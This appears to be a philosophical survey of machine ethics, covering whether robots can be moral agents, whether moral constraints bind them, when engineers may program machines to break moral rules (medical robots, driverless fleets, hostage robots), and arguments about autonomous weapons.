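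Engineers could instead build machines to act as though they had duties. Eggert calls this the Moral Room, after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese, a language he does not understand. She objects, citing the 2015 paper, that such a machine would not act for the right reasons. A moral agent notices what is morally at stake, can weigh conflicting values in a new situation, and is troubled by the thought of getting it wrong.

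Her objection shows that the machine does not respect anyone's rights, but the pedestrian may care more about whether it brakes. The 2017 thesis would leave the pedestrian worse off than the Moral Room would, because a robot without constraints should run her over whenever that has the best results. She could then complain only of bad luck, unless some human had wronged her earlier by building or deploying the robot.

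Eggert thinks machines' lack of agency makes the rules for weapons considerably stricter than the rules for soldiers. Soldiers who kill innocent people often have an excuse, because they act under duress or without knowing the facts, but a machine cannot have one. The stricter rules do not quite follow from this, since an excuse only spares someone blame for an act that was still wrong. Her point about partiality is stronger. A person may refuse to give up her life to save five strangers, but a machine has no life of its own to favour. Talbot and colleagues could agree with this, because a consequentialist counts everyone's interests equally.

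### Agency without consciousness

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that moral agency requires consciousness, a claim some philosophers reject. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no inner experience, and Véliz considers algorithms a kind of moral zombie. On this view, an agent can take other people's pain into account without having felt every kind of pain, but it needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are.

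Gudmunsen (2023), in the Leeds thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, holds that a moral agent must have intentional states such as beliefs, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. Gudmunsen argues that consciousness cannot be a condition because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. One could object that people do know other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. It is less clear that this restriction answers the objection that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. For example, people could recognise gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about its atoms, even though those atoms were essential to its being gold.

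Gudmunsen thinks present machines fail for a different reason. An artificial system can respond to moral reasons, but typically only by deferring to someone else's moral judgment, so it is not autonomous. Gudmunsen suggests engineers might avoid this by letting artificial agents evolve instead of designing them.

Semler argues that consciousness is not required for any of the capacities that moral agency seems to need. Beliefs do not have to feel like anything. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country takes her passport to Zurich without any special experience of believing it. This also bears on the 2015 paper's claim that a machine could not have even a belief-like attitude about what counts as a reason. If a machine believed that helping a stranger was right and wanted to do what was right, Semler thinks it would help for a moral reason. A zombie that had hurt someone could explain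 why this was wrong and offer to compensate the victim, and Semler sees no good ground for denying that it was responsible.

Semler admits that no such being exists and that the argument is partly speculative. The everyday examples show that conscious people have beliefs they are not experiencing. They do not prove that something with no experience at all could have beliefs. But Semler also objects that neither the 2015 paper nor the 2017 chapter explains why a lack of consciousness would rule out moral agency. This objection is more serious for the chapter, because its argument starts from consciousness.

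In the thesis, Semler also questions whether constraints apply only to full moral agents. Lennie, the cognitively impaired man in *Of Mice and Men*, does something wrong when he kills someone, even though he is not responsible for it. A child who punches a classmate also does something wrong. Semler concludes that acting wrongly requires only intentional action and some grasp of moral concepts, while responsibility also requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. If so, constraints could bind a machine long before anyone could hold it responsible.

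This distinction helps settle whether moral constraints bind the sociopathic soldier in the 2015 example, who does not see harm as a reason to stop. If that exempted him, he too should kill one person to cure a billion headaches. On Semler's account, the constraints bind him if he acts on purpose and has some idea of what is wrong. But they would also bind a machine that acted on purpose and had moral concepts.

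### Moral reasons or acceptable answers

In the thesis, submitted in January 2025, Semler argues that existing systems do not meet even this lower standard because they lack the mental states that intentional action requires. Semler also asks whether ChatGPT might nevertheless act for moral reasons. In its training, human raters rank possible answers, a separate model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that should rank highly. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some systems that learn from rewards act for reasons in a minimal sense, because they work out several steps ahead which choices will earn the most reward. Semler assumes that ChatGPT's training is of this kind, which is doubtful because a model of raters' rankings does not predict what will happen next.

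Semler argues that even if ChatGPT has reasons, they are not moral ones. It avoids sexist text because raters rank such text low, and it would write sexist text if they ranked it high. Semler compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

The comparison is a little unfair. A kind adult might have grown up cruel if her parents had praised cruelty, but it does not follow that she is kind in order to win their praise. Semler answers that children become able to criticise the principles their parents taught them, and that learning patterns and human rankings does not seem to give a system this ability. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, also treats as essential the ability to step back from what one wants and ask whether it would be right to act on it. A machine that only predicts human verdicts does not do this, and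 neither does one that treats every moral question as being about maximising utility. The robot that Talbot and colleagues recommend might therefore make no moral judgments, which they could accept. But Sparks sees no reason to think that machines capable of moral judgment are impossible.

A model's scores on moral tests do not settle whether moral constraints bind it. Semler describes how researchers at Microsoft gave language models the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to assess a person's stage of moral development. Each model read a dilemma, proposed a resolution, rated a list of ethical considerations and picked the four most important. GPT-4's answers showed post-conventional reasoning, the most advanced level. Delphi, a system trained on people's ethical judgments, did better on moral benchmarks than language models without that training, but it was still biased and inconsistent.

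A model that had learned which considerations thoughtful people mention would do well on such tests whether or not those considerations motivated it. Cases where raters reliably prefer a wrong answer and the model still gives the right one would be better evidence. Newer models far outperform the versions of ChatGPT that Semler discusses, but Semler's objection is about what the training rewards, so higher scores alone do not answer it.

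### If machines could act for moral reasons

If a machine did act for moral reasons, both texts would lose a premise. The right-reasons objection would no longer count against letting the machine choose whom to kill, so sending it to war would be easier to justify. But moral constraints would now bind it, so it would have to fight under stricter rules and would not be allowed to shoot the doctor to end the siege.

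It may be hard to tell when robots have become agents. The Philosophers' Magazine noted in its review that part of the problem is choosing the right moral approach when nobody is sure whether robots are conscious. If people wrongly assume a robot is not an agent and follow the 2017 thesis, the robot will do wrong whenever it breaks a constraint. If they wrongly assume it is an agent, it will respect constraints that do not apply to it, and people it could have saved will die.

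A machine that was a moral agent would also revive the 2016 worry about making beings with moral standing do our bidding. Semler suggests that this worry might not always arise, because if moral standing requires consciousness and moral agency does not, there could be moral agents to whom nobody owes anything. An army could then use weapons that act for moral reasons without wronging them by letting the enemy destroy them. Semler thinks that such agents might still be unsuitable for some decisions, such as sentencing criminals, but that anyone who says so must explain why those decisions need a conscious agent.

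## When people may build robots that break moral rules

Even if moral constraints do not bind robots, they bind the engineers who build them. For this reason, according to The Philosophers' Magazine, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves did not conclude that people may build robots that maximise good results. An engineer who programs a medical robot to put a fatal drug in the water supply may be guilty of a killing even though the robot is guilty of nothing, just as someone who rolls a boulder at a hiker is guilty.

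But the engineer knows less than the person with the boulder. When she writes the program, she might not know whether the robot will ever have to choose between lives, or who will die if it does. Talbot and colleagues argued that she may sometimes ignore constraints because the choice will probably never arise. Francis and Karhu doubt this, but they think she may sometimes ignore them because she does not know who will die.

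### A small chance of killing

If the chance of curing a headache falls by half, the reason to try is half as strong. Talbot and colleagues suggested that the constraint against causing harm may weaken faster than the probability of harm falls. On this view, as Francis and Karhu report it, it might be wrong to kill one person to relieve any number of headaches, yet permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. So if there is only a 0.01% chance that a robot will ever face the choice between one life and a billion headaches, an engineer might be allowed to program it to kill the one person.

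A simple formula, which is not from the chapter, illustrates how this could work. Let *p* be the probability that the choice arises. Suppose the reason to cure the headaches has a strength of 100 × *p*, where 100 is the most that any number of headaches can weigh, and the constraint has a strength of 1,000 × *p*². If the choice is certain to arise, *p* is 1 and the constraint outweighs the headaches by 1,000 to 100. If *p* is 0.0001, the headaches count for 0.01 and the constraint for only 0.00001, so the engineer may go ahead. If the constraint's strength were 1,000 × *p* instead, it would be ten times as strong as the benefit at every probability, so the rarity of the choice would make no difference.

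The argument therefore needs something like the squared term. Francis and Karhu would find it surprising if reasons not to harm had a different structure from reasons to benefit, and they call the premise controversial even among philosophers who think that no number of headaches can justify a death. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach, for example, developed a theory of risk for people who hold that view. It keeps a standard axiom called Independence. Roughly, if one option is better than another, a small chance of the first is better than an equal chance of the second. Anyone who accepts this axiom and thinks it better to spare the person when the choice is certain to arise must also think so when the choice has a 0.01% chance of arising.

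Talbot and colleagues applied their argument to driverless vehicles, which they said would "very rarely" be in situations where respecting rights conflicts with maximising utility. Francis and Karhu reply that this may be true of one vehicle but not of a fleet. If each vehicle has a 0.01% chance of a collision that poses this conflict and a company sells 100,000 vehicles, the company should expect about ten such collisions. The chance of none is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%.

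This reply succeeds against the appeal to rarity, because a carmaker writes one program for the whole fleet and can be practically certain that it will kill someone. The illustrative formula also shows something odd about the original premise. If the carmaker treats each vehicle as a separate decision, the benefits across the fleet add up to 1,000 and the constraints to 1. If it makes a single decision for all the vehicles, the expected benefits are still 1,000, but the constraint against about ten nearly certain killings has a strength of around 10,000. It is hard to believe that the program is permissible if the carmaker decides vehicle by vehicle but impermissible if it decides for all of them at once.

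But the fleet calculation does not show that the carmaker must respect every constraint. Nobody knows who the ten victims will be, and each road user's own risk may still be tiny. If a constraint protects people individually, perhaps the relevant risk is the risk to each person, not the near certainty that someone will die. This defence no longer depends on the choice being rare. Rarity would do little to defend autonomous weapons anyway because, as Purves and colleagues pointed out in 2015, a weapon will make lethal decisions all the time.

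### What engineers do when they program a machine

Francis and Karhu agree with Talbot and colleagues that people may sometimes build machines that do what a person may not, because they reject what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis. According to this thesis, engineers may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human could permissibly do it there. The thesis underlies a natural way to decide how a car should behave in a crash, which is to ask how an impartial human should steer it.

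Their objection begins with the point that programming a robot gives it a disposition rather than making it perform a single act. A car programmed to brake for pedestrians may never meet one, or it may meet hundreds. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the right disposition to have can lead to the wrong act. For example, if other people can see how someone is disposed to behave, she can be better off being disposed to act irrationally because of how they will treat her.

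Francis and Karhu imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. It programs them to attack as soon as anyone takes hostages, which will predictably kill both the hostages and the kidnappers, and it makes the program public. Would-be kidnappers know they will almost certainly die, so probably nobody takes hostages. Francis and Karhu think the department may well be allowed to do this. But if a kidnapping did happen, it would seem wrong for an officer controlling a robot by hand to order the same attack. The program does good because people know about it in advance, and once hostages have been taken, it has already failed to deter the kidnappers.

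"When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" argues that it would likewise be permissible, almost certainly, to build a machine that would destroy the world if a rival state launched nuclear weapons, provided that rival states were certain to be rational and nothing could go wrong. Those conditions are hard to meet. Real kidnappers may be desperate, or may not have heard about the robots, and then the hostages die for nothing. The hostage case still counts against the Reduction to Acts Thesis, because a counterexample only has to be possible. But a police department relying on it would have to count the hostages it expected to kill as well as the kidnappings it expected to prevent.

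The hostage case doesn't depend on the robots being machines, either. An officer who could make herself unable to back down would deter kidnappers just as well. Francis and Karhu therefore consider a replacement, the Reduction to Dispositions Thesis. Under this thesis, engineers may program a machine to do something if and only if an impartial human facing the same pattern of situations could permissibly acquire a disposition to do it. They leave open whether the thesis is true. Becoming disposed to torture llamas might be bad for a person, or for the world, even if she never met one, and perhaps nothing comparable is bad about a machine with the same disposition.

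### Not knowing who will die

The hostage robots are useful because people know about them, but Francis and Karhu also give an example in which publicity makes no difference. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have the same rare disease and the blood types A, B and AB. The disease will develop into one of three equally likely stages, the same one in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A medical robot can then give a drug either to all three or to none. The drug kills the patient who would have lived and cures the other two.

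A doctor who controls the robot and knows which stage the disease has reached would, by giving the drug, kill one healthy patient to save two, and most people would object to that. Now suppose an engineer must program the robot irreversibly before the disease develops. Each patient has a 2/3 chance of dying without the drug and a 1/3 chance with it. Programming the robot to give the drug is therefore in every patient's interest, and Francis and Karhu conclude that the engineer may do it, even though the robot will then kill one patient to save two, which the doctor may not do.

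One objection is that the engineer already knows enough to see that this is wrong, because she would think it wrong to give the drug whichever stage she learned the disease had reached. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend the principle that someone who knows she would rank two options the same way however the facts turned out should rank them that way now. This principle seems to show that the objection is right.

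Francis and Karhu reply with an example about delivering aspirin. Many people think it better to prevent one death than any number of headaches. The extra traffic from delivering aspirin for minor pains is bound to kill a few people, so on Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle anyone who holds this view ought to want the deliveries to stop, but hardly anyone does. The example also helps to explain why the headache argument in the 2017 chapter is tempting, because it suggests that people care less about whether someone will die than about whether they can tell who it will be.

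Francis and Karhu argue more directly by splitting the drug into three, each of which affects only one patient. When the stage is still unknown, giving Ali his drug cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. A surgeon would operate on an unconscious cancer patient at those odds, even though she might kill him. The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle, whether or not the others have had their drugs. And giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original one. This argument is hard to reject because each drug can harm only the patient it is meant to help.

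That feature also limits how far the argument extends. Francis and Karhu mention a community that fits its ambulances with AI-controlled brakes that will not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more deaths among the patients on board than it would prevent. Everyone in the community might be safer overall, yet Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill find the arrangement intuitively wrong. Francis and Karhu claim only that an act has some justification if it is in everyone's interest in advance. A driverless car that swerves into a bystander to save two other people looks more like the ambulance than the drug, since the bystander was in no danger until the car turned towards her.

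Designers may also be unsure which moral theory is true. The Philosophers' Magazine lists this among the questions that *Robot Ethics 2.0* raises about driverless cars. The medical robot is an easy case. Utilitarians would give the drug even if they knew who would die, and, if Francis and Karhu are right, people who accept constraints may program the robot to give it, so the engineer can go ahead without deciding which theory is true. She does have to decide in the ambulance case, because a utilitarian may want the brakes and most other people will not.

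### Justifying every stage

Johann Frick proposed a test in 2015 that the medical robot fails. He argued that people may adopt a procedure with several stages only if what happens at each stage can be justified to each person at that time. He applied this to stages carried out by programmed machines as well as by people. By the time the robot gives the drug, it is killing one identifiable patient to save two others, and presumably nobody could justify that to the patient.

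Frick's own example, as Francis and Karhu describe it, involves a hundred children with paraplegia. A doctor can start an automatic process that picks ten of them by a fair lottery, performs fatal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Frick thinks this would be wrong, although each child has a 90% chance of a cure and might reasonably prefer those odds to staying paralysed. Yet he thinks it would be permissible to give every child a pill with the same odds. He attributes the difference to a stage in the automatic process when a machine kills ten children whom the lottery has already picked.

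Francis and Karhu reply that machines are not moral agents, so at that stage there is nothing to justify. People can ask whether the doctor should have started the process, but once they have judged all the human actions, no question remains. Francis and Karhu also change the example so that the doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten children at random, and other people then use the bodies for research. None of the children objected to the research. Frick's test gives no reason to forbid this, because nobody knows who will die when the doctor presses the button and the later research harms no one. But this case seems just as wrong as the original. They conclude that the wrong in both cases is killing children to use their bodies.

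That undermines Frick's evidence for his test but doesn't refute the test, since the automatic process might be wrong for two reasons. Still, Francis and Karhu have the stronger argument. The patient whom the robot kills can demand a justification from the engineer, who can answer that the program halved the patient's risk of dying. The patient may not be satisfied, but it is unclear what more he could ask of the robot.

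Francis and Karhu's view is harder to defend if someone can still stop the robot. Suppose the disease reaches the stage that is harmless to Ali, and a nurse sees that the robot is about to kill him. If it would be wrong for a doctor to give the drug, it seems right for the nurse to unplug the robot. But then it seems irrational for the engineer to program the robot to do something she can foresee someone ought to prevent.

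One response is that engineers may program machines to break constraints only when nobody will be able to intervene. Another is that people should stand by a fair procedure once they have used it. Suppose ten people can either share goods equally, with ten units of wellbeing each, or hold a lottery in which eight get twelve units and two get five, an average of 10.6. Once they have drawn lots, it seems fair to keep to the result, even though the two losers would be better off with equal shares. This is plausible when the stakes are modest, but a nurse watching Ali might reasonably feel that a life is different. The first response has an awkward consequence for weapons, because it would permit only those that nobody could call off.

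### The contract between combatants

Ali, Bianca and Annabelle all stand to gain from the program that may kill one of them, but the civilian doctor whom a weapon might shoot to end a siege does not gain from a policy of shooting such doctors, because it puts her at special risk from the start. Enemy soldiers are a harder case, since many people think that soldiers accept the risk of attack when they take up arms. Purves and Jenkins later developed an objection to autonomous weapons with Michael Skerker that depends on whether soldiers also accept the risk of attack by machines.

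In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) had already accepted that machines might become better than people at picking out legitimate targets in some restricted settings, such as attacks on ships or tanks. But he adopted Nagel's view that hostility is a relation between persons. On this view, an attacker must acknowledge the person under attack as a human being even while trying to kill him, and nobody does this if a robot decides to attack.

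Sparrow saw a difficulty with this, because it treats the robot as the killer when the robot might be only a tool of the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows who is there either. If she can still respect the people she kills, perhaps an officer who launches a robot can too. Sparrow therefore based his objection on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but people understand it as an insult to his humanity, and that is enough to make it wrong. Sparrow cited a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and took it to mean that most people think killing someone by robot treats him like vermin. On this basis he supported a ban. The survey is weak support for these conclusions, since people might be hostile because they expect the robots to malfunction, and an objection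 based on convention could disappear as people got used to the weapons.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Skerker, Purves and Jenkins try to give the idea of disrespect a firmer basis. They start from the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to fight, whichever side has the better cause. On this account, soldiers who kill each other within the rules do not wrong each other. By enlisting, a soldier gives up her claim not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gains permission to target them in return. This exchange is a contract only in the sense that it models what soldiers' roles commit them to; nobody actually signs it.

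A soldier can give up this right only to someone capable of having duties, because only such a being can hold a permission. Skerker and colleagues think such a being must understand what a human life is worth. People get that understanding partly from valuing their own lives and projects and knowing that they will die, and a machine has no life to lose. Skerker and colleagues consider a machine worse placed in this respect than a sociopath, who at least cares about himself. An officer cannot pass her permission to a machine, just as a business executive cannot let his seven-year-old daughter make his decisions in a negotiation. If the officer sends an autonomous weapon, she violates the rights of the soldiers it kills, even if it attacks only combatants and follows every rule.

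Skerker and colleagues concede, as Young would later argue, that the 2015 right-reasons objection "cuts both ways", because it would favour replacing soldiers with machines if most soldiers killed from evil motives. The new argument requires only that a soldier be capable of acting for moral reasons, whether or not he does. The racist soldier of 2015 presumably has that capacity, so he no longer resembles a machine, while the sociopath still does. The new version also has an answer to Wood's complaint that bad reasons make a bad agent and not a bad act: the officer's act is wrong because it violates the victim's rights.

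It also fits better with the claim that constraints do not bind robots, since the officer is the one who breaks the contract. And it separates weapons from driverless cars more cleanly than the 2015 paper did, because cars do not target anyone. The separation is still incomplete, because Skerker and colleagues say that civilians, too, accept the risk of accidental death in war only from people who can weigh their lives with proper reluctance, and a pedestrian might say the same about the risk from drivers.

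The weak point is the claim that the officer has handed the killing over to the weapon. A soldier might give the enemy officer permission to attack him by any lawful means, including a machine. Skerker and colleagues reply that a weapon that picks its own targets is too much of an agent for the officer to count as the one targeting the soldier. They compare her to an accountant who may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm. But an accountant who runs the papers through tax software has not betrayed anyone, so their reply depends on whether the weapon is more like the other firm or the software.

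They grant that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is only a means by which a person kills, so their objection applies only to sophisticated ones. An engineer who improves a crude weapon until it reliably spares people who are wounded or surrendering therefore makes it subject to their objection, as with the 2015 landmine example.

Skerker and colleagues do not claim that their case against autonomous weapons is conclusive. They set conscripts aside, although conscripts fight in many wars, and they acknowledge that other philosophers reject the equality of combatants. They aimed partly to explain why so many people find these weapons repugnant, though one of the three admits to being no more averse to being killed by a robot than by a terrorist. Their model also allows a different bargain. They say soldiers accept the rules of war partly because the rules limit needless suffering, and a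 soldier who may one day want to surrender has good reason to prefer an enemy that will recognize the attempt.
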